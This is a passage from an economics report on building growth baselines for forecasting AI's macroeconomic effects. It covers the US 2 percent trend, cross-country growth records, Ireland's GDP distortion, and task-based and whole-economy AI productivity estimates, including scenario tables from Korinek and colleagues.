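| 2007 | 2.19% | 18% too high |

All six projections are too high. The postwar average is 2 percent because faster growth before 1973 offsets slower growth afterwards, and an economist in 1973 could not have known the slowdown was coming. Still, an error of 49 percent over 52 years amounts to only 0.8 percentage points of growth a year. Although the trend poorly predicted the level of income half a century ahead, it was a fairly good guide to whether growth would be nearer 2 percent or 10.

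### How many observations 150 years contain

A century and a half of annual figures provides less evidence about long-run growth than the number of observations suggests, because most of the variation from year to year comes from recessions and recoveries. The average growth rate over a given period depends only on income at the beginning and the end.

The growth record since 1870 contains six separate 25-year periods to compare with the next 25 years, and three separate 50-year periods. Overlapping periods give more numbers but not much more information, since 1950–1975 and 1951–1976 share 24 of their 25 years.

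Since 1947, annual growth per person has had a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If yearly deviations from the average were independent, the 78-year average would have a standard error of about 0.25 points, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. Halving this margin of error would take another 234 years of data.

The forecast's margin of error would be narrower if income always returned to the same trend line. It did after the Great Depression, which Fernald and Jones regard as strong support for the standard theory. But it has not done so since the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2025 income was 15 percent below the 1947–2007 trend. Assuming a fixed line would therefore leave out much of the uncertainty.

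The record has even fewer observations of the events that matter most for AI. Only a handful of technologies, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer, have changed work throughout the economy since 1870. They overlapped with one another, and with two world wars and a large expansion of schooling. Erdil and colleagues found a similar weakness in the data on research, where 67 annual figures held only about as much information as three independent ones.

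### Did electricity and computers change the trend?

Charles Jones is the economist most closely associated with the 2 percent chart, which appeared in his doctoral dissertation. In a passage of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that Conversable Economist quotes, he lists inventions from electric lighting to the internet and notes that none seems to have changed America's long-run growth rate. Many of these inventions also gave researchers better instruments and tools, which made them more productive.

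The simplest reading of the record is that even the greatest inventions do not raise the growth trend, so AI probably won't either. This reading is appealing because it takes the data at face value. Forecasters have often expected a new technology to change growth, but it has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years.

Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes another possibility, that each great invention kept growth from falling. Ideas get harder to find, so an economy with only the steam engine or only electricity would soon run into diminishing returns. AI might be the next such invention, allowing 2 percent growth to continue for perhaps another 50 years.

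The semi-endogenous example shows how AI could have a large effect even if the growth trend stays flat. Suppose human research effort stops growing today, but AI keeps total research effort growing at 4 percent a year. After 50 years, income per person would be 2.6 times today's level, compared with 1.7 times without AI. AI would have raised income by more than half, yet the chart would show the same 2 percent line as before. The line can stay straight even when individual discoveries arrive irregularly, as long as research effort grows steadily.

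Under both readings, growth with AI would be near 2 percent. Under the first, growth would be the same without AI, while under the second it would be lower. The slow growth since 2007 could be a lull between major technologies, which would fit the second reading, but it could also be the result of a financial crisis and ordinary bad luck.

Jones and Tonetti's experiment of freezing automation in 1950 also supports the second reading, but it depends on uncertain automation dates. The growth record alone provides no such comparison, because no one can observe a United States that never adopted computers.

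Jones does not think the chart settles the matter. He calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects weak links to delay the acceleration. In the San Francisco talk, he says his career has biased him towards the pessimistic view, but that he finds the case for a profound change over the next 25 years persuasive. He treats continued 2 percent growth as the worst case.

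### An economy that could not manufacture workers

Both readings also treat AI as another invention like electricity. But throughout the 150 years of data, no economy could respond to a labour shortage by manufacturing more workers. Motors and computers replaced people only in particular tasks, and those people moved to others.

Because of this limit, capital had diminishing returns and research effort depended on the number of educated people. Transformative AI would loosen both constraints at once, so the old trend would no longer describe the process that produces growth. Fernald and Jones similarly warned in 2014 that even the recent past could be a poor guide to the future, and that growth could explode if capital replaced labour entirely.

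They illustrate the change with a Cobb-Douglas economy in which machines gradually take over workers' tasks. Output per person grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by 1 minus the capital share. TFP growth of 1.3 percent a year then has very different effects:

| Capital share of income | Long-run growth of output per person |
|---|---|
| 33% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 13% |

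Technology grows at the same rate in every row, but only the first two rows resemble the American data, where the capital share has stayed well below one-half for most of the period. A model fitted to those data could get TFP growth exactly right and still greatly underestimate growth after automation. However, this economy has no weak links, so it may overestimate growth at high levels of automation.

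A change of this kind also weakens confident forecasts of explosive growth, because they use numbers from the same period, such as returns to research measured for human researchers and elasticities measured for ordinary machines. If the old economy is a poor guide to how AI would affect growth, a modeller cannot discard its 2 percent trend and keep its returns to chip research unchanged.

Von Foerster's population forecast failed because birth rates fell. An AI economy could also meet new limits, perhaps in electricity supply, regulation or what people want to buy, that could not have appeared while labour was the scarce input. The change of regime is therefore a reason to widen forecasts in both directions, but it does not determine how much probability to put on growth of 2, 10 or 30 percent.

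### Baselines that already include AI

In the latest data from FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita*, output per person grew 1.8 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This figure includes whatever AI had contributed by then, so it does not measure growth without AI.

Official forecasts have the same problem. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more businesses adopt generative AI, but it expects slow growth of the labour supply to hold back economic growth. In its February 2026 projections, AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in nonfarm businesses over the coming decade. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Philip Luck describes this as the agency's first such adjustment.

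CBO's forecast already includes some of AI's effect on growth, so an economist who uses it as a baseline and then adds the full effect will count part of it twice. This matters little for a prediction of 30 percent growth but a great deal for modest estimates. Acemoglu, for example, puts AI's entire contribution at about 0.07 percentage points a year, which is less than CBO's adjustment for AI.

CBO's forecast is also lower than the familiar trend. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. Subtracting population growth of 0.3 percent leaves about 1.5 percent per person, or roughly 1.4 percent without AI's contribution. The forecast is therefore between the averages since 2007 and since 1947, and a model calibrated to 2 percent growth without AI starts about half a point above it.

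The adjustment is small compared with CBO's own uncertainty. CBO gives about a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. But small changes matter for government budgets. Luck reports CBO's estimate that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth moves federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years.

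Luck doubts that the evidence yet justifies including AI in the forecast. American labour productivity grew about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4 percent a year after 2022. Some economists attribute the faster growth to new technology, but Luck argues that it came from companies keeping more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later letting their workforces shrink. The industries that had kept the most extra workers slowed their hiring the most, while none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries' productivity would grow faster.

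This is good evidence against a large effect of AI on whole industries up to 2024, when the industry data end, but weak evidence about the more capable systems that followed. Luck also cites a measure of TFP that corrects for how intensively businesses use their workers and equipment, which rose only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. That figure is more recent, but it covers only one year of a volatile measure. Growth since 2022 is a doubtful baseline because it may include a contribution from AI, a temporary adjustment in hiring, or both.

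### Persistence and slow diffusion

Despite these weaknesses, the American record supports some conclusions about the near future. Growth per person has stayed between about 1 and 3 percent in most long periods, through wars, a depression and several waves of invention. Large departures, such as the collapse of the early 1930s and the boom that followed, had identifiable causes. Until AI can replace workers across much of the economy, a forecast in this range is a sensible starting point for the next few years.

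Important technologies have also spread slowly. Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and electrification took about 50 years to transform factories and cities. Jones gives a similar period for computers. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the electrification of factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

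Much of the delay came from the changes that had to accompany the technology. Factories needed new layouts before electric motors were much use, and companies had to reorganise to benefit from computers. AI might shorten some of this work by designing the new layouts and software, and offices can use it on equipment they already have. Adoption would still take time, because it would also require construction, regulatory approval and managers willing to change how their companies operate.

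But slow diffusion does not guarantee slow growth. The next table shows how many percentage points a technology would add to annual growth, depending on its eventual effect on output and how long it takes to spread.

| Eventual rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Twofold | 7.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Tenfold | 25.9 | 9.6 | 4.7 |

If AI raised output by 20 percent over 50 years, its effect would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in American growth. A tenfold gain over the same period would more than triple the growth rate. The experience with electricity and computers therefore makes 30 percent growth within a few years look unlikely, but it does not rule out growth of 5 to 10 percent over several decades.

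## What other countries' growth adds to the baseline

Part of American growth began abroad, because ideas, machines, money and researchers cross borders. Other countries' records also show how differently rich economies can grow over half a century, which is a reason to use a wider baseline than a single steady growth rate.

### Ideas that cross borders

A firm in Ohio can use a process discovered in Osaka. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) therefore attributes long-run American growth to discoveries made all over the world. Most countries depend on foreign ideas far more than the United States does. *International Technology Diffusion* (Keller 2004) reports that foreign technology accounts for 90 percent or more of their productivity growth. In 1995, seven rich countries did about 84 percent of the world's research and development.

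In *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1994) estimate that about half of productivity growth comes from foreign technology, even in the United States. They use patents to trace where ideas go, because an inventor has little reason to pay for a patent in a country where nobody will use the invention. In *International technology diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1999) fit a similar model to the five leading research economies: the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. They find that foreign research is about two-thirds as potent as domestic research, and that the United States and Japan together drive at least two-thirds of growth in each of the five countries. The diffusion rates that Keller quotes from this work imply that an idea takes about 11 years, on average, to reach another of the five.

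These shares are rough. Keller warns that such models rest on strong assumptions that are hard to test, such as those about how the quality of inventions varies. The estimates also predate China's rise as a research power, so the foreign share of American growth could be higher now.

Ignoring foreign research can distort estimates of the returns to research, $r$. Suppose American productivity grows 1.3 percent a year, American research effort grows 4 percent, foreign effort grows 8 percent, and the two kinds of effort matter equally to American productivity. Dividing productivity growth by the growth of American effort alone gives an $r$ of 0.33, while dividing it by the average of the two growth rates, 6 percent, gives 0.22. The error disappears if research grows equally fast everywhere, but it is very large for a small country that imports nearly all its technology. Fernald and Jones reduce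 the problem by counting researchers in all the advanced countries. The widely used estimate of 0.32 is based on American productivity and American research only.

The American trend in computing power also partly reflects work done in other countries. A company in California, for example, may design an AI chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with Dutch machines.

Foreign capital can also let a country grow faster than its own saving allows. In the base case of the AK model, a country that saves 25 percent of its output grows 3.3 percent a year. If foreigners invest another 5 percent of output there, growth rises to 5 percent, although the foreigners receive the income from the extra machines. One country could therefore use foreign money to pay for an AI boom, but the world as a whole can invest only what it saves.

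### Five growth records

Angus Maddison's historical accounts allow a comparison over the same periods. The table gives growth in GDP per person, in percent a year.

| Country | 1870–1913 | 1913–1950 | 1950–1973 | 1973–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Britain | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Italy | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Japan | 1.5 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| South Korea | – | – | 5.8 | 6.1 |

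Of the countries in the table, the United States grew by far the most steadily. Britain was the leading large economy in 1870, with income per person about 30 percent above America's, but it then grew only about 1 percent a year for 80 years. Italy and Japan grew very fast after the Second World War and slowed sharply after 1973.

A country that catches up with the leader will not necessarily grow like the leader afterward, as Japan's later record shows. Jones finds that Japanese income per person peaked at 85 percent of the American level in 1995 and then fell to about 75 percent. Western Europe has stayed at around 75 percent since 1980, largely because Europeans work fewer hours.

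The Daily Economy's *US Economic Growth Looks Slow — Until You Compare It to Europe’s* reports that growth per person in the decade to 2024 averaged 1.8 percent a year in the United States and 1.4 percent in Italy, the second-fastest of the G7 group of large rich economies. Canada came last with 0.3 percent. Italy's rate is inflated because the decade began near the bottom of a long slump. A modeller who used any other G7 country to represent rich economies would still have started from a lower baseline than the American one.

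### What East Asia's fast decades show

Poor countries can grow quickly by copying technology, and also because they have little capital, so each new machine adds a lot to output. Neither advantage guarantees that they will catch up with rich countries. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, explain that standard growth theory predicts only that each country will approach its own long-run position, which depends on its institutions, schooling and investment. Forecasts that poor countries will catch up therefore rest on an additional assumption.

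Jones finds that among the mostly rich countries that belonged to the OECD in 1970, the poorer ones grew faster over the half-century after 1960, and income in 1960 accounts for about 75 percent of the variation in growth. In the world as a whole, starting income is almost no help in predicting later growth.

Japan caught up much faster than countries usually do. Countries typically close about 2 percent of the logarithmic gap between their income and their long-run position each year. Japanese income was about a fifth of the American level in 1950. If Japan's long-run position was the 85 percent of the American level that it later reached, ordinary catch-up would have added about 3 percentage points a year to its growth at first. Japan grew 5.6 points a year faster than the United States from 1950 to 1973, closing about 8 percent of the remaining gap each year.

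Catch-up growth is useful evidence about AI because AI could open a similar gap between current and attainable income in frontier economies. Suppose AI would let an economy reach four times today's income once firms had built the equipment and reorganised their work. If the economy closed 2 percent of that gap a year, AI would add about 2.5 percentage points to annual growth over the first decade. At Japan's pace, it would add about 8 points.

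East Asia's record shows that a country can build factories, housing and power stations, and move millions of people into new jobs, fast enough to grow 7 to 9 percent a year. Anyone who argues that construction or retraining must hold growth near 2 percent therefore has to explain why Japan and South Korea grew faster.

But Japan was partly rebuilding after a war, and its firms could buy machines that foreign factories had already tested. Frontier firms adopting AI would have to work out the new methods themselves, unless AI did that for them. East Asian exporters also sold to a much larger world economy, while a worldwide boom would have no outside customers. Even the fastest catch-up growth is far below 30 percent. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) lists 28 episodes since 1950 in which income per person grew more than 6 percent a year for at least eight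 years, and none of them reached 10 percent.

### Ireland's 26 percent year

Ireland reported growth close to the explosive threshold. In July 2016 its statistics office announced that GDP had grown 26 percent in 2015. The economist Paul Krugman called the result "leprechaun economics". Employment had grown by less than 3 percent.

Most of the jump came from multinational companies moving intellectual property and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries. Sales that depended on those assets, including sales of some goods that contractors made in other countries, then counted as Irish output. The accounting followed international rules, but Irish residents had not become a quarter richer.

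One such year can distort average growth over a long period. A 26 percent jump alone adds 2.3 percentage points to average annual growth over ten years and 0.9 points over 25 years.

Ireland responded by publishing another measure, modified gross national income, or GNI*. Ordinary gross national income is GDP plus the income residents earn abroad, minus the income foreigners earn in the country. GNI* also leaves out the profits of foreign-owned companies that have moved only their headquarters to Ireland. It subtracts the depreciation of leased aircraft and of intellectual property that multinationals have moved there, since the revenue that covers this depreciation is not income for Irish residents. In the first estimates for 2016, GNI* was about €189 billion and GDP was €276 billion.

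The same distortion could affect measures of AI's impact. Much of an AI company's value lies in software, which it can assign to a subsidiary abroad far more easily than it can move a factory. A country might then report an AI boom without producing or earning much more. Comparing GDP with national income and employment would reveal most such cases. So would checking world output, where one country's gain largely cancels another's loss.

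### Choosing the country that stayed rich

Modellers use the United States because it is the frontier economy, but they know that from seeing how the last 150 years turned out. An economist picking the frontier economy in 1870 would probably have chosen Britain. By 1950, British income per person was 2.2 times its 1870 level, compared with 3.9 times in the United States.

Other countries that once looked promising did worse. Pritchett and Summers note that in 1890 Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany and much richer than Sweden or Norway. On Maddison's figures, oil-rich Venezuela was richer than Britain in 1950. Selecting a country because it stayed rich and grew steadily leaves out such cases, and so understates how much a rich country's growth can vary.

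Pritchett and Summers tested how well a country's past growth predicts its future growth. Across as many as 142 countries, growth in one decade explained only 6 to 13 percent of the variation in growth in the next. On average, about a third of a country's difference from the world average persisted into the next decade. If the world average is 2 percent, a country that has been growing 8 percent a year would, on average, grow about 4 percent a year in the next decade.

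Fast growth was especially short-lived. The median episode of growth above 6 percent lasted nine years, one year more than the minimum length the method allows, and median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent. A few episodes were much longer, lasting 29 years in South Korea, 32 in Taiwan and at least 33 in China.

Their 2014 forecast for China has held up fairly well so far. One of their equations predicted growth per person of 5.0 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, compared with 9.7 percent if the recent trend had continued. Actual growth was a little under 6 percent a year, according to official Chinese figures.

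The success of a 2 percent growth forecast for the United States or Denmark is weak evidence that countries keep their own growth rates. Pritchett and Summers show that extending Denmark's growth rate from before and during the First World War, 1.9 percent a year, would have predicted its 2010 income to within about 1 percent. They explain that Denmark was already growing near the world average, so a forecast that its growth would return to that average would have given the same answer.

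It is less clear what fading booms imply about AI. Catch-up growth shrinks the gap that makes it fast, whereas AI that improves AI could add to its own source of growth. None of the 28 booms had that kind of feedback. They do suggest that fast growth often ends for reasons nobody foresaw, so a forecaster who expects an AI boom to last for decades should explain why.

### A range estimated from 113 countries

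*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) bases forecasts on this international experience. It uses income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, after filtering out swings shorter than about 15 years. The model splits each country's income into a global part, which follows the rich countries, and a national part, which drifts back towards the world pattern very slowly. For the United States, a deviation typically takes about 400 years to shrink by half.

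| Forecast of growth per person | Range with a two-thirds chance of being right |
|---|---|
| United States, next 50 years | 0.6% to 2.7% a year |
| United States, next 100 years | 0.7% to 2.6% a year |
| World, next 100 years | 1.1% to 3.0% a year |

American income would rise by 35 percent over half a century at the bottom of the 50-year range and nearly quadruple at the top. This range is about twice as wide as the 1.5 to 2.5 percent estimated from American data by treating yearly deviations as independent. There is still a one-in-three chance that growth will fall outside the wider range.

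The width of the forecast range depends partly on a judgement about how far the global growth rate can wander from its average. Müller and colleagues found that more than a century of data provided little information about this. When they assumed more wandering, the range widened and the central forecast fell, because the model gave more weight to the recent slowdown. The exact limits are therefore less reliable than the general finding that the range is wide.

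The model also assumes that the future will resemble the past century, so it doesn't specifically account for transformative AI. Its range is therefore a suitable baseline but not a complete forecast.

### Why AI would not affect every country equally

AI's effect also differs from country to country. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate the effects over ten years for the OECD. They multiply how much AI improves performance on a task by the share of tasks it can help with and by the share of firms that use it in their core business.

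The calculation uses an improvement of 30 percent, the average from three experiments. If AI could help with half of all tasks and 60 percent of firms used it, TFP would rise by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9 percent, over the decade. That is about 0.9 percent a year, and the investment that followed would bring the gain in labour productivity to about 1.3 percent a year.

| | United States and Britain | Italy and Japan |
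|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in the five most exposed industries | 23–25% | About 15% |
| Firms using AI in their core business by 2034 | 30% to about 60% | 15% to 50% |
| Added to annual labour productivity growth | 0.4 to 1.3 points | 0.2 to 0.8 points |

The most exposed industries include finance, software and professional services, where AI could help with 50 to 80 percent of tasks. In farming, mining and construction, the share is 10 to 30 percent. Adoption also differs between countries. Conversable Economist describes surveys in which American workers were more likely than Europeans to use generative AI, and American users spent more of their working time using it.

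Labour productivity in the G7 rose only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, so adding even 0.8 percentage points would more than double that rate.

However, Filippucci and colleagues base exposure on what language models could do in 2023, with or without extra software built on top, so their estimates exclude AI agents that complete a day's work on their own. The researchers also inferred current adoption in Britain and Japan from other national characteristics, because those countries had no comparable surveys. The ranking of countries could change if AI became good at physical work, since Japan, Germany and Italy have more manufacturing for robots to improve. The estimates are best read as the effect of office assistants spreading at different speeds.

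### The same AI boost on three baselines

Suppose AI adds 1 percentage point to annual growth for 20 years. The table applies this boost to the 2 percent trend and to both ends of the 50-year range for American growth from Müller and colleagues. Income starts at 100.

| Growth without AI | Income after 20 years without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 113 | 137 | 22% |
| 2.0% | 149 | 181 | 22% |
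| 2.7% | 170 | 207 | 21% |

AI raises income by almost the same proportion in every row, but income after 20 years differs widely. If growth without AI would have been 0.6 percent, income with AI ends up at 137, which is 8 percent below the old trend. An observer who assumed a 2 percent baseline would conclude that AI had failed to raise income, even though it had raised it by more than a fifth. If growth without AI would have been 2.7 percent, income would reach 170 without any gain from AI, and the same observer would wrongly credit AI for the growth above 2 percent.

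The baseline matters much less if AI's effect is enormous, because the effect would be obvious without a careful baseline. A boost of 18 points would multiply income by 30 on the lowest baseline and by 43 on the highest.

### How to build a better baseline

A modeller should choose countries by a rule that uses only information from the start of the period, such as taking the 15 richest countries in 1900 or 1950. This keeps countries that later fell behind, such as Argentina, in the sample alongside the United States. Countries that were far behind at the start belong in a separate group, because their growth is evidence of how quickly economies can adopt existing technology, not of how quickly the frontier advances.

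The modeller should measure growth over several long windows that each start and end at similar points in the business cycle. Where multinationals distort GDP, national income or a measure like GNI* is a better guide. The modeller should estimate the returns to research using research from all the countries whose ideas the economy uses.

The baseline should be a range. For the United States, a reasonable central range is 1.5 to 2 percent, which runs from the budget office's current outlook to the long-run trend. A reasonable wider range for the next 50 years is 0.6 to 2.7 percent. Data from before the recent spread of AI are safest, because later figures may already include some of its effect.

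AI's contribution needs a range separate from the baseline, with stated assumptions about capability, adoption and weak links. Liu and McKibbin recommend this separation for long projections. They exclude major technological breakthroughs from their baselines because the nature of these breakthroughs is too uncertain. This exclusion makes the baselines useful for comparing scenarios. Such a baseline describes growth without an AI breakthrough, whether or not one is likely.

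If AI's effects are modest, the baseline may be a larger source of uncertainty than AI. The American baseline range is 2.1 points wide, while the OECD's estimates of AI's effect in the United States span 0.9 points, although the OECD's estimates cover ten years instead of 50.

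## Whole-economy simulations and what drives their results

The OECD estimates in the previous section come from multiplying a few numbers together. Economists using the same method have forecast between 0.07 and 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Fuller simulations add investment, unemployment and research, and some produce growth of 15 or 20 percent a year. These additions explain part of the difference, but most of it comes from assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how soon.

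### Adding up savings task by task

The method rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose reviewing contracts accounts for 1 percent of GDP and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper. The economy can then do the same work as before and have 0.2 percent of GDP left over for other things, so TFP rises by 0.2 percent. Hulten's theorem extends this reasoning to the whole economy. If markets are efficient and the savings are small,

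$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{share of GDP in the affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving}.$$

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, applied the theorem to AI. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, sets out the inputs side by side:

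| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs on each task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

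The first two inputs explain about four-fifths of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from ratings of how much time a language model could save on particular tasks. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that work requires. It measures a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP, so it fits the formula less closely. But the ratings behind the 20 percent date from 2023, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, so that figure is probably too low now.

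Both calculations take the second input from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would pay for itself in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes AI will not get any cheaper. The share would rise to about 50 percent in ten years if computing costs kept falling 22 percent a year, and to 80 percent if they halved every year. Their objection is sound, although computer vision may be a poor guide to other kinds of AI.

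The savings come from trials of AI assistants. Acemoglu averages a 40 percent gain for analysts with a 14 percent gain for customer service staff in their first month with the tool. Aghion and Bunel use the 25 percent gain that customer service staff reached later, and add a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu left out because its task was so narrow.

Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year when they use the lowest and highest defensible values for every input. They also compare AI with two earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s. Both increases were temporary. By that standard, 0.68 points would not be unusual for a major technology, but the comparison holds only if AI resembles those technologies.

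Hulten's theorem gives only the gain in TFP, so it leaves out the extra investment that higher productivity encourages. With a capital share of one-third, a 6.8 percent rise in TFP would eventually raise output by about 10 percent. The theorem also ignores new products and AI's effect on research, which is why Aghion and Bunel regard their estimate as something of a lower bound. But they also worry that a few large companies control the data and computing power AI needs, and could keep out competitors who would spread the gains.

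The theorem is also accurate only for small changes. If AI made tasks worth 18 percent of GDP free, the formula would give an infinite TFP gain, because the logarithmic cost saving would be infinite. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the true gain would be 49 percent, because the free tasks' share of total costs would fall to zero.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

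*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the task-by-task sum inside a model of the whole American economy. It uses three scenarios to show what different beliefs about AI would imply for the economy by 2030. Korinek and colleagues do not offer the scenarios as predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. The institute's parent company, Anthropic, sells AI and has a commercial interest in what people expect of it, though Korinek and colleagues say the views are their own.

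The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62 percent, and everyone else, from electricians to care workers. AI affects the first group directly and the second only indirectly.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
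| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
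| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

#### Tasks and adoption

The model still centres on Hulten's sum. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of human tasks, people use it 40 percent of the time, it cuts costs by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, and labour earns 60 percent of income. Multiplying these gives 3.2 percent. The exact solution is 2.9 percent, because tasks lose weight as they get cheaper when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Faster research brings the total to 3.1 percent.

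All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of human tasks and people used it for 10 percent of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all human work. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude, so it is a rough guide to AI as a whole. The 10 percent is a judgement. About 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, but most used it for only a few tasks.

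From there, AI's reach and use follow S-shaped curves, and the scenarios diverge mostly after 2027. By 2030, AI is involved in 4, 12 or 30 percent of human work, depending on the scenario. If we count only the work in which AI replaces people, the substantial scenario automates about 2.4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, not far above the 1.7 percent that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950. The extreme scenario automates nearly 9 percent a year.

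#### The supply of capital

GDP rises much more than TFP in these scenarios because firms invest in the equipment that automation requires. In the substantial scenario, TFP contributes about 3 points of the 8.3 percent gain in GDP and extra capital contributes more than 5, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point.

How much capital the economy can add in four years is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. That is half the long-run response in the research they draw on, but more than households' past saving would allow in five years. They justify the assumption by pointing out that investors worldwide fund computing capacity, which takes only a year or two to build.

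Results in the extreme scenario depend heavily on how strongly the supply of capital responds to returns. If it responds only a third as strongly as assumed, GDP is 21 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage is 9 percent below it, because firms pay more for scarce equipment. If investors supply any amount of capital at today's return, GDP is 43 percent higher and the average wage rises by 30 percent.

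#### Losing one job and finding another

When AI takes over tasks in an office, the firm needs fewer people at the old wage. Cognitive wages could fall until everyone had work again, but in the model they close only half the gap to that level each year, so firms lay workers off. Many of those workers have to look for jobs outside their own occupational group, where an hour of searching is normally 17 percent as effective as an hour inside it. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician and many people would be trying to switch at once.

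In the extreme scenario, 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030. Wage flexibility largely determines whether these workers face unemployment or low pay. If wages were fully flexible, under 3 percent of them would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42 percent below the no-AI path. If wages were very rigid, 24 percent would be unemployed, and their wages would be slightly above the no-AI path. GDP varies much less, from 37 percent above the no-AI path with fully flexible wages to 29 percent above it with very rigid wages.

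The true disruption could be worse, because layoffs in the model do not reduce spending. In a real economy, people who lost their jobs would buy less, and other firms might then lay off workers too.

#### Growth without AI

Korinek and colleagues measure every effect against a baseline economy in "normal times". GDP grows 2 percent a year, of which 1.67 points come from output per worker and 0.33 from a larger workforce. Unemployment stays at 3.8 percent. The baseline starts in 2024, which they treat as the last year before the use of language models spread, so it largely excludes the effects of AI.

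The path has no uncertainty range. The modest scenario's gain of 1.6 percent is less than a year of normal growth, and actual growth varies enough that nobody could tell that gain from ordinary variation by looking at GDP.

#### Why faster research adds so little

AI speeds up research in the model, but even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. The share of GDP spent on research follows a preset path, starting at 3.5 percent, so AI raises research effort only as much as it raises GDP. A third more research makes ideas grow at most a third faster. Ideas were growing less than 2 percent a year, so this adds about half a percentage point to their growth, and only near the end of the period.

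The short horizon is therefore only part of the explanation. If AI had multiplied research effort tenfold in mid-2026, the same equation would put the stock of ideas 36 percent above the no-AI path by 2030. Research adds little because Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can automate it only as far as it automates everything else, with laboratories and other physical work still limiting progress. That assumption is reasonable for the average field in the next few years but less convincing for software and mathematics, which need little physical work.

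The model also cannot produce explosive growth. New ideas make people more productive, but they do not improve AI or automate tasks, because each scenario fixes AI's progress in advance. The only remaining feedback loop runs from output to research and back. A 1 percent rise in research eventually adds 0.35 percent to the stock of ideas, which raises output by at most 0.35 percent, so each round is at most about a third as strong as the last and the effect fades.

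Korinek also worked with Davidson on the four-sector model, in which growth can explode, so the two models' results differ because of what each model includes. Korinek and colleagues say their research effects are likely a lower bound. Their model represents rapid AI self-improvement only as a higher assumed gain on each task.

#### What the survey was for

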